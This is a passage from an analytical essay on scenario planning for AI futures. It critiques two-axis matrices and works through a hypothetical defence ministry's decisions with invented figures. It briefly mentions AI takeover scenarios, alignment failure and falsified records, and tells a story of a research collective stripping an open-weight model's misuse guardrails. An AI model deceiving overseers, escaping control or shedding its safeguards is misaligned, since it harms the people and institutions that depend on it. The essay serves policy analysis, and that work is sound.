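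Diffusion can also disappear when planners summarise a set of scenarios. CFG's nine parameters include one for powerful open-weight models and one for guardrails against misuse. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), which tells CFG's five stories in full, places them on a chart with two loosely defined axes, the speed of AI progress and the concentration of development. Neither axis shows whether criminals misuse the models, although this is much of the difference between the two endings of one story, *The Plateau*.

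### When both poles are true

An axis from "concentrated" to "widespread" makes the two opposites, but the UK Government Office for Science expects both by 2030. It thinks a few large companies will probably keep dominating frontier development, while many capabilities behind the frontier become cheap and common.

Its scale for distribution can't easily show this. At the low end, a few companies and countries monopolise the frontier, closed models far outperform open-weight ones, and high costs limit public access to the best systems. At the high end, many developers compete, open-weight models are about as good as closed ones, and everyone can afford the best. *Transformation Economy* gets the lowest score because two American companies hold nearly all of the market. A planner who looked only at that score would expect capability to be scarce, but in the story AI is affordable for most purposes,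 and open-weight models about 18 months behind the frontier give criminals and other attackers significant help.

### RAND's *Wild Frontier*

Of RAND's eight scenarios, *The Wild Frontier* gives non-state actors the largest role. Governments fail to control either the ingredients of AGI or the finished models. Export controls don't work, and new manufacturers soon learn to make advanced chips. Models spread because developers publish them, thieves steal them, or AGI proves cheaper to build than expected.

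Companies then rush to use AGI before their competitors do, and non-state actors use it for their own ends. The leading developers try to keep superintelligence under control, but less cautious ones train it too. People give AI systems work that is too complicated for anyone to check, and some of the systems malfunction, perhaps damaging critical infrastructure. Pavel and colleagues are mainly concerned that the United States might be overloaded by sudden job losses, sophisticated criminal hacking and hostile states at the same time. Its adversaries would be under strain as well.

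They compare the spread of AI with hacking, which many governments and private groups can already do, and with the 1960s, when China's first nuclear test made it seem possible that many more countries would build the bomb. Hacking is the closer parallel for a gang, because a gang can copy a model as it would any other file. The fear in the 1960s was about states, which would have needed large industrial plants to build the bomb.

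The scenario is much vaguer about the nonstate actors. The term covers everyone from corporations to political radicals, and Pavel and colleagues don't say how long after the leading developers each group gets AGI, or what AGI would let it do that it couldn't do before. A defence planner would need to know both to decide what to protect first.

The scenario is also oddly grouped with those in which many actors develop AGI, since publication and theft can spread a model that only one developer was able to build. Pavel and colleagues recognise how easily people can upload and download models, and expect them to spread if their owners want them to. But no scenario describes a future with one developer and thousands of unauthorised users. The United States leads and keeps its technology from hostile actors in *The New '90s*, while the AI systems themselves take power in *The AGI Coup*. The missing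 future would matter a good deal to the ministry, because the United States would still lead while gangs attacked allied networks with an American model.

### Catching up is a different problem for a gang

Sullivan and Feldman's second axis is whether AI breakthroughs are easy or hard to copy. In their *Foreign Affairs* essay, they write that what matters about the spread of AI is "how quickly, to whom, and on what terms". The axis deals mostly with how quickly AI spreads, and the party doing the copying is usually China.

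To match the United States across its economy and armed forces, China would need a model and the hardware, infrastructure and skilled people behind it. A gang needs one working copy of the model and enough rented computing power to run it. After a single theft, catching up could therefore be easy for a gang but still hard for China.

The stories partly support this. Non-state actors are a major concern in World Three, where copying is easy. Washington strengthens its cyber and biological defences and looks for ways to work with Beijing to keep superintelligence from irresponsible groups. But Sullivan and Feldman give a similar warning about World One, where copying is hard, if both powers reach superintelligence. Since the danger can arise whether copying is easy or hard, planners can't use this axis to predict whether they will face it.

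### Is diffusion already settled?

The best defence of leaving diffusion off the axes is that the method's rules put predetermined elements in every scenario instead of on an axis. If criminals will have capable AI in any plausible future, an axis with "criminals have no capable AI" at one end would fill half the matrix with implausible futures.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota nearly take this position. They think a much wider, "possibly near universal" set of actors will probably have access to AI below the frontier on every path they consider, including one where progress stalls. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) offers a good reason to agree. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, so the models already published will stay available whatever governments decide next.

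This resembles Wack's example of rain on the upper Ganges, except that Wack could say how many days the flood would take to reach each city. Writers of AI scenarios make very different assumptions about the delay:

| Story | Assumed delay behind the frontier |
|---|---|
| *Decentralised Mayhem* (CFG) | Four months until an open-weight model rivals the best closed one |
| *Take-Off* (Government Office for Science) | About six months until the public can use a system as good as the best; open-weight models have fallen further behind |
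| *Transformation Economy* (Government Office for Science) | About 18 months for open-weight models |
| The ministry's four stories | About two years for criminal gangs |

These figures are assumptions in stories, not measurements, and they don't all describe the same delay. Still, the longest is six times the shortest, which is good evidence that the timing is unsettled. Measuring today's lag would help the ministry with next year's plans, but the lag in 2032 will depend on decisions that developers and governments haven't made yet. In *Take-Off*, notable developers stop publishing weights, to protect them and to limit misuse. In *Big AI*, another of CFG's stories, pressure from investors and fear of legal liability have the same effect.

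Cass-Beggs and da Mota also recommend limiting the spread of systems that could help attackers cause catastrophic harm. If such limits can work, the timing of the spread isn't fixed, even if these systems are bound to spread eventually.

A few months can make a large difference. At the rate the AI Futures Project estimates, the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four to four and a half months. When the best systems can do a task that takes a skilled person 40 hours, systems six months behind can manage about 15 hours, and systems two years behind between 40 minutes and an hour. With a doubling time of seven months, which the Government Office for Science also cites, the systems two years behind could manage nearly four hours. (These figures come mainly from software tasks, so they are a better guide to hacking than to most other crimes.)

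The ministry's planners were therefore right to treat the spread of AI to gangs as settled, but they should not have assumed that the delay would be two years.

### What gangs can do, and whether defenders keep up

The damage a gang could do with a given model is also uncertain and depends on the kind of attack. A hacker may need little more than the model and a computer, but someone who wants to make a biological weapon also needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill, some of which governments can restrict. In *A Bright Winter*, the calm ending of CFG's *Plateau*, cybercrime rises, but specialised biology models still can't accurately simulate particular viral mutations, and international rules have made biological supply chains more secure.

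In the British scenarios, criminals don't necessarily have weaker tools when the lag is longer, or do more damage when their tools are better. In *Open Frontier*, progress slows after 2028 and open-weight models come close to the best closed ones. Most businesses see no need to pay for anything better, so the value of the leading developers falls. Chinese systems become the usual choice outside the United States and Europe. Criminal groups and states can automate hacking campaigns that last for weeks, and attackers generally outpace defenders.

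*Transformation Economy* has a much longer lag than *Open Frontier* but faster progress. From 2029, its best systems can do most of what a remote worker does. Open-weight models 18 months behind would start to reach that level around the middle of 2030, so by the end of that year criminals might have better tools than in *Open Frontier*, where even the best systems fall short of that level. Yet *Transformation Economy* scores 4 out of 5 for security and *Open Frontier* scores 2. The scores also cover whether AI stays under human control, so crime is only part of the difference. Still, a planner who considered only the quality of criminals' tools would probably have reversed the ranking.

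The lag also gives defenders a head start, but they can waste it. In *Decentralised Mayhem*, a company called FrontierAI makes a breakthrough in 2027 with a closed model, and four months later its open-weight competitor OmniAI has a model that rivals it. OmniAI worries about misuse, so it publishes the model without the software that turns it into a reliable agent and adds guardrails meant to resist harmful retraining. Hobbyists soon write their own agent software. By December, a research collective has broken the guardrails without making the model less capable, and uncensored versions are circulating online.

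OmniAI urges everyone to improve their security, but few organisations do. The automated attacks that follow aren't especially sophisticated, but they succeed because there are so many of them and the targets, including retailers, logistics networks and local governments, are poorly protected. By mid-2028, closed-model companies are selling more powerful systems for cyber defence, but the worst of the damage has already happened. The same four-month lag could have led to a very different outcome if the victims had been better prepared.

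### Keeping only the misuse cases

CFG left out a scenario in which powerful open-weight models exist without large-scale misuse because it wanted a manageable number of scenarios and thought those with misuse were more relevant to policy. It accepts that such a scenario is possible and says unlikelihood was not why it left the scenario out.

That choice is defensible for a set meant to warn governments, because officials need more preparation for a wave of ransomware than for a future in which free software works well. But it could mislead a reader who compares the stories to decide whether to restrict open-weight models, because in none of them are very powerful open models available and little goes wrong. *A Bright Winter* only partly fills this gap. It has useful open models and few disasters, but FrontierAI's big training run also disappoints, so weaker AI could explain why so little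 goes wrong.

The parameters have a related gap. CFG defines guardrails against misuse as safeguards in closed frontier models and in biological design tools, sufficient to prevent harm on the scale of a million deaths or 100 billion dollars of damage. A developer could meet that standard even if criminals did all their work with an open-weight model. The open-weight parameter records whether anyone has published a model trained with more than 10²⁷ computing operations. Because this threshold is fixed, the parameter doesn't measure how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier. A published model above the threshold might be level with the frontier in one year and far behind it a few years later.

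The missing case matters to the ministry because it might want to use open-weight models itself. It could run them on its own computers, keep its data at home and continue working if an American supplier withdrew. In *Decentralised Mayhem*, governments are slow to regulate open models partly because they have come to rely on them for similar reasons.

### The ministry's matrix with a lag axis

Suppose the ministry's planners make one axis the lag between the release of a leading American or Chinese system and the release of an open-weight model that is equally good at breaking into networks. The poles are "under six months" and "over two years". The planners' voting rule allows one technological axis and one political axis, so the lag replaces the pace of AI progress, and they assume that progress continues at its 2026 rate.

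The planners work through one threat to see whether the new axis affects the budget. Whenever a much better system comes out, it can find flaws in the ministry's logistics software that earlier systems missed. The ministry uses the best American system to look for the same flaws, then needs nine months to repair and test everything. If China leads, the American system arrives four months after the Chinese one, so the ministry finishes in month 13. Gangs can start exploiting the flaws in month 5 if the lag is short, or month 25 if it is long. (All these figures are invented.)

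| | The United States leads | China leads |
|---|---|---|
| **Lag under six months** | Gangs can attack for 4 months before the repairs are finished | Gangs can attack for 8 months before the repairs are finished |
| **Lag over two years** | The ministry finishes 16 months before gangs can attack | The ministry finishes 12 months before gangs can attack |

If much better systems come out every four months, the top-left box is worse than it looks. Each new period of exposure to attack would begin just as the last one ended, so the ministry would always be exposed.

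The split budget spends more on the ministry's own staff than the draft budget, which gives most of the money to one American supplier. Suppose better-trained staff could cut the repair time from nine months to four. With a short lag, this would remove the exposure if the United States leads and reduce it from eight months to three if China leads. With a long lag, it would make no difference to this threat, since the ministry already finishes in time.

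In the original matrix, the single supplier gave the ministry more effective forces in both scenarios where the United States led, so a minister confident of American leadership had good reason to sign the contract. In the new matrix, she would also need to be confident that gangs will stay far behind. If they don't, the split budget could be better even if the United States leads, because the ministry's most urgent problem would be repairing its own networks.

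A short lag also makes the contract worth less, because the ministry would be paying a high price to have American systems only a few months before it could download something equally good. But relying on open-weight models has risks too. In *Open Frontier*, countries that adopt Chinese systems become dependent on them for their security. A gang could also download whatever model the ministry used and practise attacking it in private.

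The new matrix no longer includes the pace of AI progress, and the lag means less without it. If the best systems stopped improving in 2029, gangs two years behind would catch up in 2031, before the plan ends, and the bottom row would turn into the top one. Using the lag and AI progress as the two axes wouldn't solve this, because the two boxes where progress plateaus would end up with much the same scenario.

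The poles could also be better chosen. The 18-month lag in *Transformation Economy* falls between them, but for this threat it would work like the long one, because the ministry would finish its repairs in time whichever country led. The useful dividing line is the ministry's own repair time of 9 to 13 months. To see which side the lag falls on, its analysts could build a copy of the logistics network and count the months between the first break-in by a closed system and the first by an open-weight model.

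## What four equal quadrants distort

Some weaknesses of the ministry's matrix come from its layout, so better axes would not remove them. Any two uncertainties produce four boxes of the same size with one story in each. A reader who takes that layout literally can misjudge how likely each future is, how much a story leaves out, when events happen and who gets hurt.

The examples here return to the ministry's original axes, the pace of AI progress and the US–China lead. Their probabilities, losses and prices are all invented for illustration.

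### Equal boxes, unequal odds

Suppose the planners put the chance that AI progress accelerates at 50 per cent, and the chance that the United States leads in 2032 at 80 per cent. If neither affects the other, the probability of each quadrant is the product of the probabilities of its two outcomes. *Express* and *Branch Line*, where the United States leads, get 40 per cent each (0.5 × 0.8). *Other Platform* and *Freight*, where China leads, get 10 per cent each (0.5 × 0.2).

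Multiplying is not enough if the two uncertainties are linked. Let p be the probability of acceleration, q the probability of a US lead, and r the correlation between them. A positive r means that acceleration and a US lead tend to come together, a negative r means that they tend not to, and zero means there is no link. Then:

P(accelerates, United States leads) = pq + r√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

The first term is 0.40. The square root is √(0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.2, so with r = 0.4 the second term is 0.08 and *Express* gets 48 per cent. Subtraction gives the other boxes, since the two accelerating boxes must add up to 50 per cent and the two American ones to 80 per cent.

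| Quadrant | Equal weights | No link (r = 0) | Linked (r = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Express* (accelerates, US leads) | 25% | 40% | 48% |
| *Other Platform* (accelerates, China leads) | 25% | 10% | 2% |
| *Branch Line* (plateaus, US leads) | 25% | 40% | 32% |
| *Freight* (plateaus, China leads) | 25% | 10% | 18% |

With these values of p and q, a correlation of r = 0.4 means that the United States leads in 96 per cent of the futures where progress accelerates and 64 per cent of those where it plateaus. r can't go above 0.5, because at that point the probability of *Other Platform* is zero.

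There are good reasons to expect r to be positive. Segal writes in *The AI Balance of Power* that AI's influence on geopolitics will depend on the technology's trajectory. Many leaders of frontier laboratories believe that more computing power, more data and larger models will keep producing predictable gains. If they are right, acceleration should favour the country with the most advanced chips, which for now is the United States. If larger training runs stop producing such gains, Chinese developers have time to catch up, and manufacturing matters more. Sullivan and Feldman also consider an extreme case in which AI begins to improve itself and the leader's advantage becomes self-reinforcing.

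But r could also be negative. Pavel and colleagues, who admit that RAND's two axes are not fully independent, give one mechanism. If training became cheaper and easier, more developers could build powerful AI, and the United States would find it harder to dominate the field or to hold others back with export controls. Cheaper training would probably speed up progress too, so acceleration would come with a weaker American lead. The ministry's story for *Other Platform* begins this way, with a Chinese laboratory that needs fewer chips. At r = −0.4, *Other Platform* has a probability of 18 per cent and *Freight* only 2 per cent. The planners can't measure r, but they can argue about which mechanism is more convincing, which they would have no reason to do if they used a blank matrix.

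Equal weights can also reverse a decision. On the objective of having effective forces, the ministry's ranking favoured the split budget over the single supplier, with rank totals of 17 and 19 (lower is better). The single supplier was one rank better in both stories where the United States led and two ranks worse in both stories where China led. With an 80 per cent chance of a US lead, the single supplier is ahead by an average of 0.4 ranks (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2), and it stays ahead as long as that chance is above two-thirds. Ranks are a crude measure, but only the weights changed here. The correlation doesn't affect this choice, because the gap between the two budgets is the same whether or not progress accelerates, but it matters a great deal for spending that would help in only one box.

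The areas in CFR's matrix also do not match expert opinion. The two quadrants with coherent governance fill half of the diagram, yet more than 80 per cent of the experts surveyed put governance in the fragmented half. That figure is a share of respondents and not a probability, but the diagram does not show how lopsided their opinions were.

Some practitioners argue that equal treatment keeps unlikely futures from being neglected. *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?* (Millett, 2009) sets out their argument that the least likely scenario is sometimes the most threatening, or offers the greatest opportunity, and so needs more attention than the "most likely" one. This is a good reason to write *Other Platform* in full even if its chance is 2 per cent, but a weaker reason to give every box exactly one story. If *Express* covers nearly half of the probability, the planners might learn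 more from two contrasting versions of it than from a fourth quadrant they hardly believe in.

### What a single story leaves out

A quadrant can also contain very different futures. Suppose the ministry scores the damage to its forces by 2032 on a scale from 0 to 100. If progress plateaus, the damage is 10 when the United States leads and 20 when China does. If progress accelerates and AI systems stay aligned, the damage is 10 when the United States leads and 40 when China does. If progress accelerates and alignment fails, the damage is 100 whichever country leads, because the systems the forces depend on no longer follow anyone's orders. The planners estimate a 30 per cent chance that alignment fails if progress accelerates.

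| Quadrant | Damage if aligned | Damage if alignment fails | Average damage | Variance inside the quadrant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Express* | 10 | 100 | 37 | 1,701 |
| *Other Platform* | 40 | 100 | 58 | 756 |
| *Branch Line* | 10 | – | 10 | 0 |
| *Freight* | 20 | – | 20 | 0 |

Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, measures how widely outcomes are spread. In *Express*, the average damage is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 100 = 37, and the variance is 0.7 × 0.3 × 90² = 1,701. The dashes mark the simplifying assumption that alignment failures do no extra damage when progress plateaus, although falsified maintenance records could do a lot of damage.

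The law of total variance splits the overall spread into the spread that remains inside the quadrants and the spread between their averages:

Var(damage) = average of the variances inside quadrants + variance of the quadrants' averages

With equal weights, the variance within quadrants is (1,701 + 756) ÷ 4, or about 614, and the variance between their averages is about 332. About 65 per cent of the variation is therefore within quadrants, where the axes can't explain it. With the likelihoods from the linked case above (48, 2, 32 and 18 per cent), the variance within quadrants is about 832 and the variance between them is about 167, so the share within quadrants rises to about 83 per cent. The share rises because *Express*, the likeliest quadrant, also has the widest range of outcomes.

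If the planners write a single story for *Express* in which AI works as intended, they will record damage of 10, tied for the lowest in the matrix. The average under their own assumptions is 37, nearly twice as high as in *Freight*, so a minister using the matrix to choose which future to prepare for would rank the futures in the wrong order.

Crossing AI progress with alignment, and letting the US–China lead vary inside the boxes, would explain far more of the variation. With even odds on progress and the lead, and the same 30 per cent chance of failure, only about 10 per cent of the variation would remain inside the boxes. With the linked likelihoods, about 2 per cent would remain. The ministry ruled out this pair, among others, when it allowed only one technological axis.

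The shares depend on the invented numbers. If the damage from alignment failure were 50 instead of 100, the share of variation inside the quadrants would be 38 per cent with equal weights and 80 per cent with the linked likelihoods. If the damage stayed at 100 but the chance of failure were only 5 per cent, the shares would be 46 and 87 per cent. The second figure is higher than before because a smaller chance of failure also brings the averages of the four quadrants closer together. Someone who thinks alignment failure is unlikely can therefore still find that it accounts for most of the variation, as long as the damage would be very large.

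Defenders of the matrix can fairly answer that scenarios aren't limited to the two axes. Pavel and colleagues include other variables where they consider them important, such as relations between industry and government, the effect of AGI on citizens, and countries' appetite for global governance. A third uncertainty can therefore still appear in the scenarios, but the writers normally give it only one value within each quadrant. In *Express*, for example, alignment holds, so a reader would need a second version in which it fails to learn how much the outcome depends on it.

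Four scenarios can't cover everything. Sullivan and Feldman say they could have added more axes or treated each one as a spectrum, but that two outcomes per question make planning easier. Their argument justifies having few axes, but not choosing them without asking which uncertainty would do the most damage. The ministry's voters never had to consider that question.

### Futures that change boxes

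The earliest scenarios described sequences of events. According to Millett, Herman Kahn used the word for something much like the synopsis of a play or film, and wrote several hypothetical paths to nuclear war. Ian Wilson, a planner at General Electric, and Pierre Wack at Shell then redefined a scenario as a future state, regardless of the steps that led to it. Millett's contrast slightly oversimplifies Wack's work, since his "phantom" scenarios differed from the others in when the oil shock came. But the two-axis matrix fits the later definition very well, because each pole describes a condition without specifying when it begins or how long it lasts.

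Suppose the ministry divides its six-year plan into two halves. In each half, AI progress can plateau or accelerate, and either country can lead, which gives four possible states per half and sixteen paths across the plan. Only four of those paths stay in one quadrant. If the planners think there is a 20 per cent chance that the pace changes between the halves, and an independent 20 per cent chance that the lead does, the probability of staying in the same quadrant is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 per cent. That leaves a 36 per cent chance that the ministry would face more than one of its scenarios during the plan.

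The order of events affects what the ministry should buy. If AI progress accelerates until 2029 and then stops, the ministry needs frequent upgrades early on and the right to renegotiate later, when prices fall. If progress stops first and then accelerates, it can use cheap tools for three years but must be able to replace them quickly. Both paths include a period of acceleration and a stop, but they call for different contracts, which a matrix of end states doesn't show.

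The ministry's signposts could also mislead it if AI progress stops and later resumes. The planners defined "plateaus" to mean that the length of task AI can complete stops doubling by 2029. Suppose the doubling stops in early 2028. At the end of that year the analysts run their tests, find no recent doubling, and report that the bottom row is more likely. The United States is ahead, so the single-supplier contract looks safe, and in 2029 the ministry gives up its right to leave. In 2030 a Chinese laboratory finds a new training method, and progress resumes faster than before. The analysts read the signpost correctly, and progress did plateau as the planners defined it, but the ministry is now locked into something close to *Other Platform* until 2032.

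The lead can also change hands. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* divides US–China competition into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is about to achieve it, only one has it, and both have it. Each government faces different choices in each phase. For example, CNAS recommends that Washington hold an exercise on when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and that it prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. A single scenario called "China leads" could include both, even though intervention would make sense only before China has AGI, and reverse engineering or theft only afterwards.

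The phase when one country is on the cusp of AGI has no obvious place on the ministry's axis. It may be the most dangerous of the four because a rival might attack then, as China considers doing in RAND's *Mushroom Cloud Computing*. CNAS cautions that the phases may blur together if AGI arrives gradually or if outsiders can't observe its arrival. That caution applies to any attempt to replace poles with phases.

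In a series of RAND exercises described in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), participants' advice on how the US government should respond to the development of an AGI depended on how long they thought the government had to act. That estimate depended on what they understood by AGI. Participants who expected a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual processes. Opinions from an exercise can't show which response would work, but these suggest that two officials could agree on the quadrant they were in and still recommend different actions, because one thought they had three months and the other three years.

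The method allows the lead to change hands within a story. All four of the ministry's stories contain dates, and a writer could have China take the lead in 2027 and lose it in 2031. Planners who read the matrix as a grid, in Ramirez and Wilkinson's sense, can also track such changes from year to year. But the finished story has to match its label. If a writer assigned "progress plateaus, China leads" produces a plot with two reversals, colleagues will probably complain that it belongs in another box. The planners could prevent this by stating that the poles describe conditions at the end of 2032, and by asking for at least one story in which conditions are different in 2029.

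### Good corners and bad corners

Crossing two axes often produces one corner where everything goes well and an opposite corner where everything goes badly. UNDP illustrates the method with fast or slow technology adoption and high or low social cohesion. Fast adoption with high cohesion gives "a thriving, inclusive digital society", while slow adoption with low cohesion gives "a divided, innovation-starved world". The first is obviously preferable, and a reader has little reason to look for problems in it, although fast adoption could put many people out of work even in a cohesive society.

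The ministry's matrix has a similar quadrant, *Express*, which combines rapid progress with American leadership. An ally of the United States will tend to hope for this future, even though the ministry ends up relying on software that none of its staff can check. In the damage example, *Express* is also the quadrant where an alignment failure would make the biggest difference.

A leadership axis that runs from "the United States leads" to "China leads" creates a further problem, because it makes a gain for one country look like an equal loss for the other. This is a poor description of a danger that threatens both countries, though it may be a fair one of a contest for customers or military advantage.

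For example, suppose two countries each decide whether to race for advanced AI or hold back. If only one races, it gains 30 and the other loses 30. If both race, each is equally likely to win, so on average neither gains anything. So far, one country's gain is always the other's loss, so no agreement could leave both better off.

Now add alignment failure. Each country that races raises the chance of a failure by 15 percentage points, and a failure costs both countries 100. The average results are then:

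| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **The United States holds back** | 0 for both | United States −45, China +15 |
| **The United States races** | United States +15, China −45 | −30 for both |

Each country still does better by racing, whatever the other does. But each loses 30 if both race and nothing if both hold back, so a verifiable agreement to hold back would now be worth 30 to each. If each racer instead raised the chance of failure by more than 30 points, its expected damage to itself would exceed the 30 it hoped to gain, and holding back would be the better choice even without an agreement.

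In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) uses a series of formal games to study the race to AGI and reaches a compatible conclusion. In an extended version of the model, cumulative risks such as misuse, misalignment and proliferation could create conditions for cooperation. Sullivan and Feldman describe the same tension in World One, where the United States and China race for superintelligence but neither wants to lose control of it. They suggest that the two countries might agree to limit development while they build safety systems, but expect such a deal to be fragile because the two sides distrust each other, compliance would be hard to verify, and either side might pull ahead by breaking it.

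An axis that runs from one country's lead to the other's can hide this shared interest. Suppose a Chinese developer falls behind and skips its safety tests to catch up. On the ministry's axis, the world has moved towards the American end, which the ministry prefers, but a failure that damages allied networks has become more likely.

Leading in AI also does not guarantee gains in power. CNAS argues that a country with AGI would still have to apply it to valuable tasks at a reasonable cost, which could sometimes prove unworkable. It lists large-scale misalignment or loss of control as one of five ways AGI could shift the balance of power, alongside economic growth, influence over information, new military capabilities and political effects. Building AGI first could therefore leave a country weaker.

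People who like the matrix sometimes accept that it exaggerates and find this useful. FoAM's *The Schwartz/Global Business Network Approach*, a guide from a network of art and research studios that uses the method in its own workshops, describes the resulting scenarios as evocative but not too surprising. It says they tend to be useful caricatures of the present rather than radically imaginative futures. FoAM also finds that working out what is most important and most uncertain can clarify an issue even if nobody goes on to write the scenarios. A caricature can start a conversation, but it is more of a handicap for alignment failure, where planners most need to imagine something unlike the rivalry they already know.

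A better defence is that the method doesn't require mirror images. RAND's outcome axis, for example, allows futures in which both the United States and its adversaries lose power. The ministry could likewise ask what would harm both countries in each quadrant. This takes a few minutes and needs no new axis, though someone has to remember to do it.

### Were the quadrants ever meant as probabilities?

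Many practitioners would object to the calculations above. They would say that planners never meant the quadrants to carry probabilities, so unequal odds are not a flaw in a matrix. Millett collects their reasons for leaving probabilities out. Numbers look more precise than anyone's knowledge allows, and they distract people from the story. Forecasts extend trends and miss sudden changes that people can imagine. Teams can usually agree on which scenarios are plausible but seldom on how probable each one is, so asking for numbers can spoil the cooperation that a workshop is supposed to build.

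This defence works when the purpose is learning. *Freight* can teach officers to ask whether their equipment will arrive in time, and that question is equally useful whether the story has a 10 per cent chance or an 18 per cent chance. Units that rehearse a week without AI find out which tasks they can no longer do by hand. They would learn the same things however likely the story is, though its likelihood may affect how often they should rehearse.

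The defence is weaker when practitioners call their scenarios equally likely. Millett reports that opponents of probabilities have wanted planners to consider all scenarios equally likely, so that they will prepare for each one. With four scenarios, that gives each a 25 per cent chance. It also makes the odds depend on how many stories people happen to write. If the ministry split *Freight* into a version with drones and a version with ships, it would have five stories at 20 per cent each, and the chance of a plateau with China in the lead would rise from 25 to 40 per cent. Calling the scenarios "equally plausible" avoids this problem, but only if it means no more than that the planners can believe each story.

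Some early scenario planners did use probabilities. Wilson's team at General Electric gave intuitive probabilities to its scenarios of what the American consumer market would look like in 1980, and finished the project before Wack's team made its name at Shell. Wilson stopped assigning probabilities later, when he worked at the consultancy SRI International and adopted Wack's approach.

Spending money brings the weights back in, whether or not anyone writes them down. Suppose a contractor offers the ministry an emergency package for *Other Platform*. It costs 3 million dollars, saves 60 million if that story comes true, and is useless in the other three. On average, it pays for itself only if the chance of *Other Platform* is above 5 per cent (3 ÷ 60). With equal weights, the expected saving is 15 million and the package looks like a bargain. With no link between the axes, the chance is 10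 per cent and the expected saving is 6 million, so it is still worth buying. With a correlation of 0.4, the chance is 2 per cent, the expected saving is 1.2 million, and the ministry would lose money on average. A minister who approves the package without discussing probabilities has still acted as though the chance were high enough. (She might reasonably pay somewhat more than the average saving for protection against a disaster, as people do when they buy insurance, but she would still have to care whether the chance was 2 per cent or 25.)

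Derbyshire (2017), in *Potential surprise theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning*, makes a deeper argument against using probabilities for decisions of this kind. He draws on the economist G. L. S. Shackle, who distinguished repeatable choices from what he called crucial decisions. People can learn how often each result of a repeatable choice occurs because it resembles many others, but a crucial decision changes the circumstances in which it is made, so nobody will face the same choice again. Derbyshire's example is the development of a weapons system, which leads opponents to respond with weapons of their own and permanently changes the strategic situation.

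The ministry's contract is similar. If the ministry commits most of its AI money to one American supplier until 2032, domestic firms may close for lack of orders, and a later minister won't have the same options. There is also no record of similar contracts to check an estimate of 2 per cent against.

Shackle proposed that people judge outcomes by how hard they find them to believe. Unlike probabilities, these degrees of disbelief don't have to add up to a fixed total. The planners could find all four stories perfectly believable, and if one became more believable, they wouldn't have to doubt the others. This describes scenario workshops rather well, and Derbyshire reports that Shackle saw an "essential unity" between his ideas and the planning at Shell.

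But the theory doesn't support treating quadrants as equal, because it replaces one way of grading futures with another, while equal quadrants leave futures ungraded. A decision-maker who follows the theory still compares what each option could gain or lose with how implausible each outcome is. If the ministry's planners find *Other Platform* much harder to believe than *Express*, the theory gives them a reason to give *Other Platform* less weight.

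Derbyshire's point about one-off decisions is a strong reason to distrust precise figures, so the ministry can work with ranges instead. If one specialist puts the chance of *Other Platform* at 2 per cent and another at 10, it is doubtful whether the emergency package is worth buying, and the two should examine why they differ. They may well disagree about whether cheaper training would help China. If both estimates were above 5 per cent, the ministry could buy the package without settling the difference.

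The ministry can also revise its estimates. Millett favours Bayesian probabilities, which start from judgement and change as evidence arrives. One of the ministry's signposts is that Chinese systems beat American ones in its own trials two years in a row. Suppose the planners start with a 20 per cent chance that China will lead in 2032 and an 80 per cent chance that the United States will. They would expect to see the signpost 60 per cent of the time if China were going to lead, and 10 per cent of the time if the United States were. If it appears, the chance of a Chinese lead rises to (0.2 × 0.6) ÷ (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1), or 60 per cent. The chance of an American lead falls to 40 per cent, well below two-thirds, the point at which the single supplier stopped being the better choice for effective forces. Without a starting estimate, the analysts could say only that the right-hand column now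 looked more likely.

Millett also argues that assigning probabilities makes people explain their judgements and forces executives to consider likely futures they would rather ignore. He bases this on more than a hundred scenario projects, most of which he ran with a probability-based method from the research institute Battelle. However, he sold this kind of work, and he doesn't compare the results with projects that left probabilities out. He recommends probabilities only when there is enough time and money, the team is comfortable with them, and the organisation trusts numbers. A defence ministry with budget officials in the room probably trusts numbers enough, but a three-hour workshop would be too short.

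Some choices don't depend on how the scenarios are weighted. In the ministry's comparison, the single supplier was cheaper in all four stories, so it is the better choice on cost alone, however likely each story is. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, look for this kind of advantage on a larger scale. They argue that the United States should prioritize avoiding strategic disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course development takes, and keep as many long-term options open as possible. Their measures include making the AI ecosystem more resilient and developing ways to counter an adversary's fast-changing military AI. A government could support these aims without deciding whether progress will accelerate or which country will lead. But it would need some estimate of the odds to decide how much to spend on them, because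 money for backup systems and spare suppliers has to come out of something else.

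## What studies show about the matrix's effect on judgement

Practitioners who leave out probabilities say that scenarios are for learning, and that managers who have worked through several futures should judge their plans differently afterwards. Researchers have seldom tested this. The usual evidence is a success story such as Shell's, but Wright and colleagues point out that such anecdotes can't show that a method works in general. Even if the ministry's contract turns out well in 2032, nobody will be able to say how much the workshop contributed and how much was luck.

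A researcher can measure people's judgement before and after they use scenarios. Such a test might show that scenarios widen people's thinking, that they make forecasts more accurate, or that readers assume the four scenarios are equally likely because their boxes are the same size. Evidence for one of these effects is not evidence for the others, and most published work is about whether scenarios widen thinking.

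### Do scenarios widen thinking?

*Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) reports a literature search that found only three experiments on whether scenario planning influences managers' judgement, all with student participants.

Two of the studies measured confidence and reached opposite conclusions. In 1993 Paul Schoemaker asked MBA students to forecast figures for a strategic issue they chose, such as a company's market share, and to put a range around each forecast. After using scenarios, the students widened their ranges. Someone who had expected a market share of 18 to 22 per cent might now say 15 to 25. Scenario planners hope for this effect because managers tend to be too sure of themselves. But Schoemaker had no control group, so the students might have widened their ranges because they had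 thought about the problem for longer.

Kuhn and Sniezek's 1996 experiment had a control group. Psychology undergraduates made forecasts covering five decades for matters such as world population and the murder rate in Chicago. Those who had used one or more scenarios were more confident in their forecasts than the control group, who had used none.

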